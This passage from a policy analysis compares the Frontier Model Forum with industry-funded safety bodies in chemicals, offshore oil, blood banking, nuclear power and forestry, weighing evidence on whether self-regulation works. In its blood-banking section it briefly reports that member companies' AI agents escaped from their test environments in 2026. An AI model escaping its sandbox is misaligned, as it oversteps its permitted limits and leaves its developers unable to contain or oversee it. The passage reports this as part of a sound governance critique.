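The cost *C* should be net of the company's own gain from the safeguard. Protecting model weights against theft may have a net cost of zero or less, so companies will do some of it without anyone checking, but the net cost of delaying a profitable model by three months could be enormous. Penalties are also limited, because a company can't lose more than it has. Thomas argues that AI developers will therefore give too little weight to legal liability for a catastrophe, since it would bankrupt them whatever the size of the damages.

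Rees's account of the nuclear industry suggests that companies may follow norms because executives hate to look careless in front of their peers and engineers think the norms are right, as well as to avoid fines or expulsion. Lenox doubts that such pressure is enough alone, because it failed to keep poor performers out of the chemical industry's programme in the early 1990s. It might work better among six companies whose experts meet regularly, but they are also racing one another to release better models.

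### Foxes and chicken coops

Critics objected to the Forum as soon as the founders announced it. Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, compared it in 2023 to foxes guarding the chicken coop. PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’* reported the linguist Emily Bender's argument that regulation had to come from outside, from a government representing the people. She also thought that fear of machines taking over distracted people from existing problems such as data theft and surveillance. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules.

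The models support Rogoyski when following a norm would cost companies more than they could expect to lose by ignoring it. Without checks or penalties, companies have no financial reason to follow such a norm, and if adoption must be unanimous, a single company could block it. Bender's demand for outside regulation follows in these cases because a government can raise both the chance of detecting violations and the penalty for them.

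But companies sometimes have reason to police themselves, so the comparison with foxes goes too far if it rules this out. An AI company may face new laws because of a rival's accident, whereas a fox loses little when another fox raids the coop. The company may also want its rivals to accept limits that it would not keep to alone. Harrison Dupré's objection is also too broad, because losing customers or membership of a respected club can also hurt a company that breaks a norm.

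Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, took a more moderate position in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). She compared relying on AI companies to understand their models' harms with asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. But she accepted that companies want to reduce some harms, because people don't want to use harmful products, and that companies need a safe place to share best practices. She called any collaborative organisation "a step in the right direction", but hoped that the Forum would quickly admit governments and civil society.

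Chowdhury pointed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, as a useful if imperfect precedent. A trust pays the board's members, so Meta does not control the money, and the board's decisions are enforceable. A similar trust for the Forum would make its staff less dependent on the six companies, but the companies could still vote down a strict norm or ignore it. Giving outsiders votes would make strict norms easier to adopt, and companies would have more trouble ignoring those norms if the Forum's decisions were enforceable.

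## What happened when trade associations set safety standards elsewhere?

Trade associations for chemical makers, oil companies and blood banks all wrote safety norms for the organisations that paid them. Members of the chemical association cut their pollution no faster than other companies. The oil association's standards fell behind the industry's best practice, and the blood banks' association advised against a test that might have kept infected blood from patients. These cases show how such associations can fail, and so help in judging whether the Forum could fail in the same ways. They can't show how often associations fail, because researchers and courts mostly study them after something has gone wrong.

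### Chemicals: codes without targets

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its own version in October 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

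The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but not results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

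King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the federal government. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical released by the size of accidental spill that companies had to report as an emergency. For a facility *i* in year *t*, the total was

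*E*<sub>it</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> (*e*<sub>cit</sub> / *Q*<sub>c</sub>),

where *e* is the number of pounds of chemical *c* released and *Q* is the reporting threshold for that chemical. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far the actual figure was above or below the prediction. This meant that they compared a large plastics factory with other large plastics factories, not with a small producer of oxygen.

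In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members had started out dirtier than their peers, which should have made improvement easier, because dirty companies usually have cheap cuts still to make. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this estimate of the programme's effect relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore fairly confident that membership had not helped, but less sure that it had done harm.

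The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also concede that members may have reported more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

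A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If companies expecting trouble with pollution were more likely to join, members would have done worse even if the programme had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. If a company joins because regulators are putting pressure on its Texas plant, its Ohio plant also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to Ohio. Changes in pollution at the Ohio plant are therefore better evidence of what membership does.

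Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants polluted more than they would have outside the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count both this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be "counter-productive at worst". Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's newer method has its own weakness, because pressure in Texas might lead headquarters to change its policy in Ohio too. But two teams using different methods failed to find the benefit that the association had promised.

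The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that members followed the codes that protected them and neglected those that mainly protected other people. An explosion wrecks the company's own factory and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The Forum's norms may likewise work best where they protect the developer too.

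The chemical association eventually changed the programme. By 2002, the industry was telling critics that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In 2005, the association required all participants to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King's account for the Tuck School of Business cites a federal report that described his research with Lenox as directly helping to improve the programme.

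Certification ended companies' self-assessment, but it doesn't necessarily make the norms stricter. An auditor who checks only whether a company has a programme for reducing waste could certify a company that reduces very little. The pollution studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end in 1996 and 2001, so their findings apply only to the period before certification.

Responsible Care failed on pollution because companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without achieving any particular result, and nobody outside checked what they had done. The Forum has much the same weakness. It lets companies decide how much help from a model is "significant" and what level of risk is acceptable, and it does not appear to audit them or penalise them for ignoring its norms.

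The Forum has some advantages over the chemical association. It examines companies' safety records before admitting them, whereas the chemical programme attracted dirtier firms. It also has six members instead of about 180, so the others would be more likely to notice a careless one.

Outsiders would find it much harder to discover that the Forum's norms were not working than they did with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. The chemical studies depended on a law that made members and non-members report the same emissions data every year. AI companies publish no comparable figures on how often their safeguards fail or their agents escape from tests. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs would be "almost impossible". Even with good data, six companies are too few for the statistical comparison that exposed Responsible Care's problems.

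### Offshore oil: the lobbyist that wrote the standards

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the main lobbyist for the American oil and gas industry and also writes technical standards that companies use around the world. The Department of the Interior, which oversees offshore drilling, has long adopted API's recommended practices as formal regulations. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, the agencies that regulate offshore safety have experts on the industry's committees and refer to the finished standards throughout their rules. The agencies often add requirements, because an industry committee does not have to consult the public as an agency does. This arrangement gives regulators expertise they could not afford to hire, but it works only if they notice what the industry has left out of the standards.

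In late 1991, API asked the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, to postpone action on safety management while API wrote its own standard. The regulator agreed and joined the committee. *API is compromised says deepwater report*, an article by Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, quotes the official inquiry's account of what followed. API published its recommended practice in May 1993, but the first edition lacked a key element of ordinary process safety and did not cover drilling rigs.

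API then spent years resisting attempts to make safety management systems compulsory, although many of its members already used them in the North Sea. The US government imposed the requirement in the autumn of 2010, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. The new rule incorporated API's own recommended practice, so API was evidently willing to write the norm but did not want the government to enforce it.

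The government acted because of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and it reported in January 2011. The report's chapter on industry, *Changing Business as Usual*, explains that there were no meaningful federal rules on how to cement a well or test the cement, or on the negative-pressure test, a basic check that oil and gas can't leak into the well. The crew and the companies had made serious mistakes with both the cementing and the negative-pressure test.

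The National Commission concluded that API's lobbying had compromised its ability to set reliable standards for drilling safety. API regularly opposed rules that would raise the industry's costs, and a regulator might turn any strict standard API wrote into such a rule. One industry representative told the Commission that API's proposals had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost every operator could easily meet. The Commission thought the weaknesses in API's standards had undermined the whole federal regulatory system, because the government relied on them.

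The evidence that API resisted regulation is strong. It is less clear how much its standards contributed to the blowout, because the regulator could have written its own rules on cement and BP could have done more than the rules required. The Commission also notes that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that the regulatory system made a large difference, but API was only one part of that system.

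API rejected the Commission's findings. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes Erik Milito, API's director for exploration and production, accusing the Commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". That was unfair, since the Commission had also listed 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which operators lost control of a well. But the Macondo blowout was the only accident the Commission had itself investigated in depth.

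The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called on oil companies to create a safety institute separate from API "or any other advocacy or trade association". The institute would audit companies, reward or penalise them, and undergo an independent evaluation after five years. The Commission cited chemical manufacturers among the industries that had improved their safety by policing themselves. The accident study supports this view of Responsible Care, but the pollution studies do not.

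API created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but kept it inside API. The centre helps companies run their safety management systems and accredits the firms that audit them. This brought more outside checking, but not the separation from the lobbyist that the Commission had considered essential. The government did more to separate its own conflicting roles. According to the National Academies, the Department of the Interior moved safety oversight and the collection of oil revenue into different agencies.

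API largely kept its position after the crisis. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators After Major Accidents* uses API's response to argue that private bodies can "grow stronger out of episodes and shocks". The government also did not adopt another of the Commission's main proposals, the "safety case", in which a company must show the regulator how it will control the dangers of a particular installation. It required safety management systems instead, although the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) notes that regulators had long used something quite similar to the safety case when approving deepwater projects.

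API's standards were weak for two reasons that may also apply to the Forum. API needed agreement among companies with very different abilities, and it had a political incentive to avoid writing anything it would not want to see in a regulation.

The Forum should find it easier than the American Petroleum Institute (API) did to agree on demanding norms. API had to consider small independent drillers as well as Exxon, whereas all six Forum members can afford expensive safeguards. The least willing member may still hold the others back, but probably because of competition rather than a lack of money.

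The Forum is also less political than API. It says it does not lobby, and there is no public evidence that it has asked a regulator to wait while it writes a norm. But its separation from lobbying is only partial, because most of its directors work in policy or public affairs for companies that do lobby. API opposed changes to an incident reporting rule that would have helped the regulator identify risks. The Forum has not opposed compulsory reporting as such, but its advice on incidents would also leave regulators with less information.

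API's history also suggests that better procedures alone would not make the Forum independent. ANSI, the American standards institute, accredits API as a standards developer, so API already had formal procedures that the Forum lacks. Those procedures did not prevent the weaknesses the Commission found.

The delay that began in 1991 is perhaps the most useful warning for legislators. Promising to write a voluntary standard can benefit an industry even if the standard is poor, because the government may wait for it. If the Forum or the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI ever asks for such a delay, legislators could set a deadline and decide in advance which subjects the standard must cover. Such a requirement would have shown immediately that API's first edition left out drilling rigs.

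### Blood banking: waiting for proof

In the early 1980s, the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB) had much more control over its members than the Forum has. Its centres collected about half of the American blood supply. It wrote the standards, inspected blood banks every year and accredited those that complied. When renewing licences, New Jersey accepted AABB's inspections in place of the state's own. The director of one New Jersey blood centre testified that AABB's standards "were basically the Bible", according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

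AIDS presented AABB with a difficult decision. Blood banks had no direct test for HIV, the virus that causes the disease, until 1985, but they could use a surrogate test, which detects something else that infected people tend to have. The most promising one detected past or present hepatitis B infection. In a government study, 88% of gay men with AIDS and all the drug users with AIDS tested positive. So did 79% of the gay and bisexual men without AIDS, who were then at high risk of catching it. Researchers expected only about 5% of other healthy men to test positive. The test would therefore exclude most high-risk donors, but also some safe ones.

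At a meeting in Atlanta on 4 January 1983, scientists from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) recommended that blood banks adopt surrogate testing, ask donors directly whether they belonged to high-risk groups, and take detailed medical histories. AABB and the other blood banks accepted only the medical histories. They argued that the other measures would cost too much and waste too much blood. Donald Francis of the CDC recalled pounding on the table and asking how many people had to die before the blood banks would act.

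AABB's leaders were more worried in private than they admitted in public. Joseph Bove chaired its committee on diseases spread by transfusion, and the court quoted his internal memos at length:

| Date | Evidence about transfusions | AABB's position |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | An infant develops an AIDS-like illness after receiving blood from a donor who later develops AIDS | Bove writes privately that his best guess is an infectious agent spread by blood |
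| January 1983 | The CDC knows of six cases linked to transfusions | A joint public statement calls the evidence inconclusive and advises against routine laboratory screening; Bove writes privately that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time" |
| October 1983 | A leading medical journal is about to publish 18 cases | Bove warns AABB's board about the article |
| December 1983 | The CDC has recorded 38 cases | AABB's lawyer tells members that courts will probably give weight to its recommendations |
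| July 1984 | A minority of an expert group convened by the federal drug regulator recommends the hepatitis test | AABB sides with the majority against it |

There were reasonable arguments against the test. Researchers estimated that about ten in every million people who received a transfusion in 1983 had a reported case of AIDS. Supporters of the test thought it would exclude 60% to 80% of high-risk donors. If all ten cases came from such donors, the test would have prevented six to eight of them, but blood banks would have turned away about one in 20 of their other male donors. In April 1984, the federal drug regulator also said that it would be unwise to adopt this test to the exclusion of others.

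This calculation was weak because AIDS can take years to develop. Cases diagnosed in 1983 came from earlier transfusions, when fewer donors carried the virus, so the figures greatly understated the danger that year. CDC scientists had warned about the long incubation period by the end of 1982. Some blood banks acted without waiting for more proof. Stanford University's began using a different surrogate test in 1983, and several in northern California introduced the hepatitis test in 1984.

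William Snyder received infected platelets during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984 and later developed AIDS. He sued the hospital, the blood centre and AABB, among others. All the defendants except AABB settled or were dismissed from the case. The jury found that AABB had been negligent in not recommending surrogate testing and held it responsible for 30% of the $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. AABB had never handled the blood Snyder received, but the blood centre's medical director testified that he would have used a laboratory test if AABB had recommended one.

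The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1996, with one judge dissenting. It held that AABB owed patients a duty of care because it had "sought and cultivated" responsibility for the safety of blood, and because blood banks, hospitals and patients relied on it. AABB argued that the evidence had been inconclusive, but the court replied that the harm only had to be foreseeable. The court also refused to give AABB the deference it might have given a government agency. AABB represented organisations with a large financial interest in the outcome, answered to nobody outside the industry and had made its decision in closed sessions.

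Justice Garibaldi, the dissenter, thought AABB should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith, because its work was so close to the government's. AABB warned that liability would discourage scientific debate and lead to badly designed standards. This objection is serious because an association that can be sued for recommending too little may recommend every possible precaution or stop giving advice.

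Other judges have disagreed about whether AABB could have foreseen the harm. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) reports that courts in New York and Louisiana followed the Snyder decision, but that the court in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* looked at AABB's conduct in the same period and found that it owed no duty. Hindsight makes it hard to judge how obvious the danger was at the time, but Bove's memos are strong evidence that AABB took it more seriously than its public statements suggested.

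AABB mistakenly demanded nearly conclusive proof before asking its members to bear a cost, while patients faced the risk of waiting. The mistake spread because so many blood banks and officials relied on AABB instead of judging for themselves.

The second part of this problem is less severe at the Forum, which doesn't inspect or accredit anyone and whose members have large safety teams that can act without its advice. By contrast, the blood centre that supplied Snyder's platelets had only a part-time medical director. A small AI developer with no biologists might depend on the Forum in a similar way, but the companies with the most capable models do not.

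The Forum is more vulnerable to the first part. Evidence about severe AI risks may also arrive late, because a model could have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it to cause harm. Safeguards cost the developer money immediately, and most of the people at risk have no say in the Forum's decisions.

Like AABB, the Forum could do harm by failing to recommend something. When members' AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, the Forum had published no document specifically on secure test environments. The case against the Forum is weaker than the one against AABB, because the companies could have taken basic precautions without its help, and nobody has shown that its staff privately thought the danger was greater than they said. But outsiders can read Bove's memos only because a patient sued. The Forum does not publish its internal disagreements either, so a similar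 gap between its private and public views could remain hidden for years.

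## When has an industry-financed safety body earned outsiders' trust?

The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident and still fund. Its board consists mainly of those companies' chief executives, so it is formally no more independent than the Forum. Yet the federal nuclear regulator praises its work, and an insurer uses its grades to set premiums. The timber industry's trade association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which certifies forest management, but later handed it to a board on which industry holds a minority of seats. SFI has won over some outsiders, but not environmental campaigners.

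### The founding of INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October, the presidential commission that investigated asked for strict government standards, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December. INPO was meant to push plants above the legal minimum, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, continued to enforce that minimum. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

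INPO is much larger than the Forum. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for oil companies. The commission put INPO's 2010 budget at $99 million and its staff at about 400, including some 60 on long-term loan from member companies. Members pay according to how many reactors they own. There were 104 reactors at the time, so they paid about $950,000 per reactor, nearly twice what each company probably pays the Forum. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as the engineers they inspect.

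In the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, described INPO as "independent of the industry" and "not an advocate". The claim of independence is hard to reconcile with INPO's board of chief executives, but "not an advocate" is fairer because a separate trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lobbies for the industry.

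### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of roughly 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watches operators handle simulated emergencies and looks at maintenance, training and how staff respond to mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to focus only on ticking boxes.

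INPO then grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a private meeting each year, its president shows the chief executives every site's grade. When the National Commission reported in 2011, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others there. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

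The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the nuclear companies own, covers damage to plants and some of the cost of lost power. It charges sites with good INPO ratings less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. A company can resign from INPO in theory, but it might then be unable to insure its reactor.

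The Forum's members face no such inspections or penalties. INPO's system would be hard for them to copy because much of each inspection team comes from other companies. Nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a direct competitor's work.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for about three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out that history in a long letter to the company's board, and the company's president sent the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

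In December 1984, INPO inspectors found that performance at the Peach Bottom plant was declining, and INPO told the company's two most senior executives. A year later, INPO gave the plant a 5. The grade improved to 4 after an inspection in October 1986. The National Commission later wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant kept running throughout, so either that rule came later or nobody applied it.

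The NRC finally closed the plant after a tip from six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to help make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to managers about what they saw, without result. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the shutdown a week later. The National Commission credited INPO's warnings with prompting the order, but Pate himself attributed it to the reports of sleeping.

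INPO's inspectors correctly identified weak supervision and low standards. But Pate's chronology doesn't mention sleeping before the shutdown, though the company's own inquiry later heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Operators presumably behave better while 20 visitors are watching, so even a thorough inspection can miss what happens on an ordinary night.

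After the shutdown, INPO became much more forceful. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company blamed the operators, but the panel and INPO both insisted that headquarters was also at fault. In December 1987, the company at first refused to let INPO see the records of its inquiry and gave way only after Pate insisted. The records included accounts of a control room in which everyone was asleep, video games and rubber-band fights.

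Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He sent copies for every member of the company's board and asked the chief executive to share the letter with the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism became public, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC also imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. The two reactors restarted in May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

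Peer pressure evidently helped remove senior executives, which few trade associations have managed. But although INPO understood what was wrong with the management, the company dismissed its private warnings for more than two years while the reactors were still earning money. The company gave way once the letter was no longer secret and the NRC had used its power to close the plant.

In the Peach Bottom case, INPO was independent enough to attack one member because the others feared that member's mistakes and wanted them fixed. Nothing in the case suggests that INPO could adopt a norm that all its members oppose.

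### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American nuclear plants have become much safer since INPO began. The National Commission reported fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what it called collective radiation accident rates. According to E&E News, 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These findings fit Rees's favourable verdict on the industry. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gave the companies' own teams most of the credit and called INPO one of several organisations that had helped.

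Companies had a financial interest in some of this improvement anyway. Place told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a company that follows good advice on avoiding one recoups the expense. INPO's success is therefore better evidence that an industry body can spread profitable safety measures than that it can impose unprofitable ones.

INPO's effect is harder to separate from the regulator's. Three Mile Island also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts, and the NRC carries out thousands of inspections of its own. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside their industry's programme, but they can't do the same for nuclear operators because all of them joined INPO. A fall in accidents after 1979 could have come from INPO, the NRC's new rules, or simply the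 fear the accident caused.

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, offers another explanation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, the companies in effect insured one another, and Three Mile Island made them realise it. If this is right, INPO was partly a way for the companies to protect their own money from one another's carelessness. A similar body might achieve much less in AI, where no comparable arrangement makes Google pay for an accident at Meta.

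### The secrecy of INPO's reports

INPO doesn't publish its inspection reports or grades, so people who live near a plant can't find out how it scored. Under rules the NRC adopted in 1990, NRC inspectors must read INPO's report on their plant but may not keep a copy or use it as a basis for regulatory action. The rules appear in *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress.

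This secrecy can also reduce what the government publishes. GAO found that over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 public notices of possible safety problems because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One would have described faulty settings on a type of relief valve at three plants. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in 16 of those it might have published. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had covered the same problem.

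GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, obtained 56 of INPO's reports and evaluations and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. The Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports the project's conclusion that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised in all eight areas the project examined. Replying to a senator, the NRC agreed that the study raised concerns that needed evaluation, and it began a detailed review of one plant, Millstone.

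In 1984 the same group had asked the NRC for INPO's reports on safety events, and it spent years in court trying to get them. It lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The judges held, by seven votes to four, that the government could keep commercial information secret if a company had supplied it voluntarily and did not customarily release it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected that an organisation could now make information confidential just by withholding it for long enough. The group also alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered a voluntary system. The majority replied that the law did not require an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public.

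INPO gave GAO several reasons for keeping its plant reports secret. Plant staff would be less frank if their words might appear in a newspaper. INPO also measures plants against standards of excellence, so a critical report could make a plant that meets every legal requirement look dangerous. Companies under public attack would defend themselves and do only what the law required. Publication would turn INPO into something like a regulator, and companies would stop treating it as a source of help.

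The argument that confidentiality encourages frankness is plausible, since Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive even in private. But it is stronger for interviews with operators than for a description of a faulty valve, and it rests largely on assertion. In 1991, an appeals court panel asked for testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected what they told INPO, but the full court set that ruling aside and decided the case without the testimony. INPO could perhaps publish each plant's grade after a few years and keep the interviews secret.

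The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants too gently. INPO's secrecy makes this complaint difficult to answer. The outsiders who trust INPO most are the NRC, which runs its own inspections, and the insurer, which loses money if INPO's grades are wrong. Both can see INPO's work, and the public has to rely on their judgment of it.

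That arrangement may be weakening. In April 2026, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. If the government inspects less because it trusts INPO, companies that stay outside INPO could escape much of the scrutiny from both.

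### Moving forest certification out of the trade association

The American timber industry established the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 and ran it through its trade association, the American Forest & Paper Association. SFI competes with the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which has generally had more support from environmental groups. Forest management is very different from reactor safety, but SFI is a useful case because its governance changed while FSC was available for comparison.

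Outsiders were wary of the scheme's early version. Virga, the association's director of forestry programmes, promised better verification in a published letter (*Sustainable Forest Industry*), but the editors replied that they would still accept only FSC-certified wood in their directory of green building products. *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative*, by the Meridian Institute, which later ran the AI Safety Fund, concluded that the industry-sponsored scheme might not address the full range of environmental and social concerns. SFI had itself sponsored the analysis, along with FSC's American branch and the retailer Home Depot, so the criticism did not come only from a rival.

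The forest industry gave up control of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in stages. In 2000, a separate non-profit board took charge of the standard. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, an account from those years, describes a board of one-third conservationists, one-third academics or other professionals, and one-third industry leaders. A panel of 18 outsiders also reviewed the programme. In January 2007, a 15-person board with members from several sectors became SFI's only governing body, according to Dovetail Partners, an environmental research group. The board later grew to 18 and represented environmental, social and economic interests equally, according to SFI's *New Members Represent Labor and Conservation*. If each sector has six seats, the economic members need at least four votes from the others for a majority.

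SFI also relies on outside auditors. A company that wants certification must pass an audit by a firm that an American or Canadian accreditation body has approved, according to the timber trade publication TTJ.

By June 2008, the scheme covered 17.5% of North America's harvestable forest, while three other schemes, including the FSC, together covered 34.5%, according to SFI (2008). By 2011, it covered more than 175 million acres (ANSI, *SFI Issues Open Letter on Value of Forest Conservation Programs*, 2011). But landowners choose which scheme to join and may prefer the easier one, so acreage is better evidence of the industry's approval than of outsiders' trust.

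Better evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators and has no commercial interest in timber. It described the two schemes as "very similar in many regards", because both negotiate their standards among environmental, social and economic interests and use accredited outside auditors. The old trade-association programme, whose audits were voluntary, would hardly have fit that description.

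The separation did not persuade campaigners. Six years later, in May 2013, ForestEthics and Greenpeace complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about SFI's claim to be independent, according to *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013). Trellis' *Who's Peddling Pulp Fiction in the SFI vs. FSC Forestry Wars?* reported that seven major companies had dropped their support for SFI. More recently, SFI rejected as false a report that called its governance heavily influenced by industry and less credible than the FSC's.

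The new board therefore narrowed the gap in trust between SFI and the FSC among neutral analysts, but did not close it. SFI also strengthened its auditing during the same period, which may explain some of that progress. SFI's origins seem to have hurt its reputation long after the trade association left, which suggests that the Forum would find it easier to bring in outsiders now than to repair its reputation later.

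### Comparing the Forum with five other bodies

The table covers the chemical, oil and blood-bank associations as they were when their norms failed, with later changes noted.

| Body | Funding | Board | Inspection | Sanctions | Publicity | Public backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member firms | One director per firm | None known | None known | Publishes norms but not compliance | Partial: laws are new and leave much detail open |
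| Chemical association (Responsible Care) | Member companies | Industry | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | Law made emissions public | Environmental regulators |
| American Petroleum Institute | Oil and gas companies | Industry | Accredited outside auditors only after 2010 | Mainly through regulators that adopted its standards | Publishes standards | Offshore regulator that relied on it |
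| American Association of Blood Banks | Mainly blood banks | Blood-bank professionals | Yearly, by the association | Loss of accreditation | Published standards but deliberated in private | Federal and state regulators that partly relied on it; courts |
| INPO | Nuclear companies, per reactor | Mainly chief executives | About every two years, by staff and peers | Poor grades, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Keeps reports and grades secret | NRC, which can close a plant |
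| SFI | Mainly forest companies | Equal environmental, social and economic groups | Accredited outside auditors | Loss of certification | Names certified companies | Forestry and consumer protection law |

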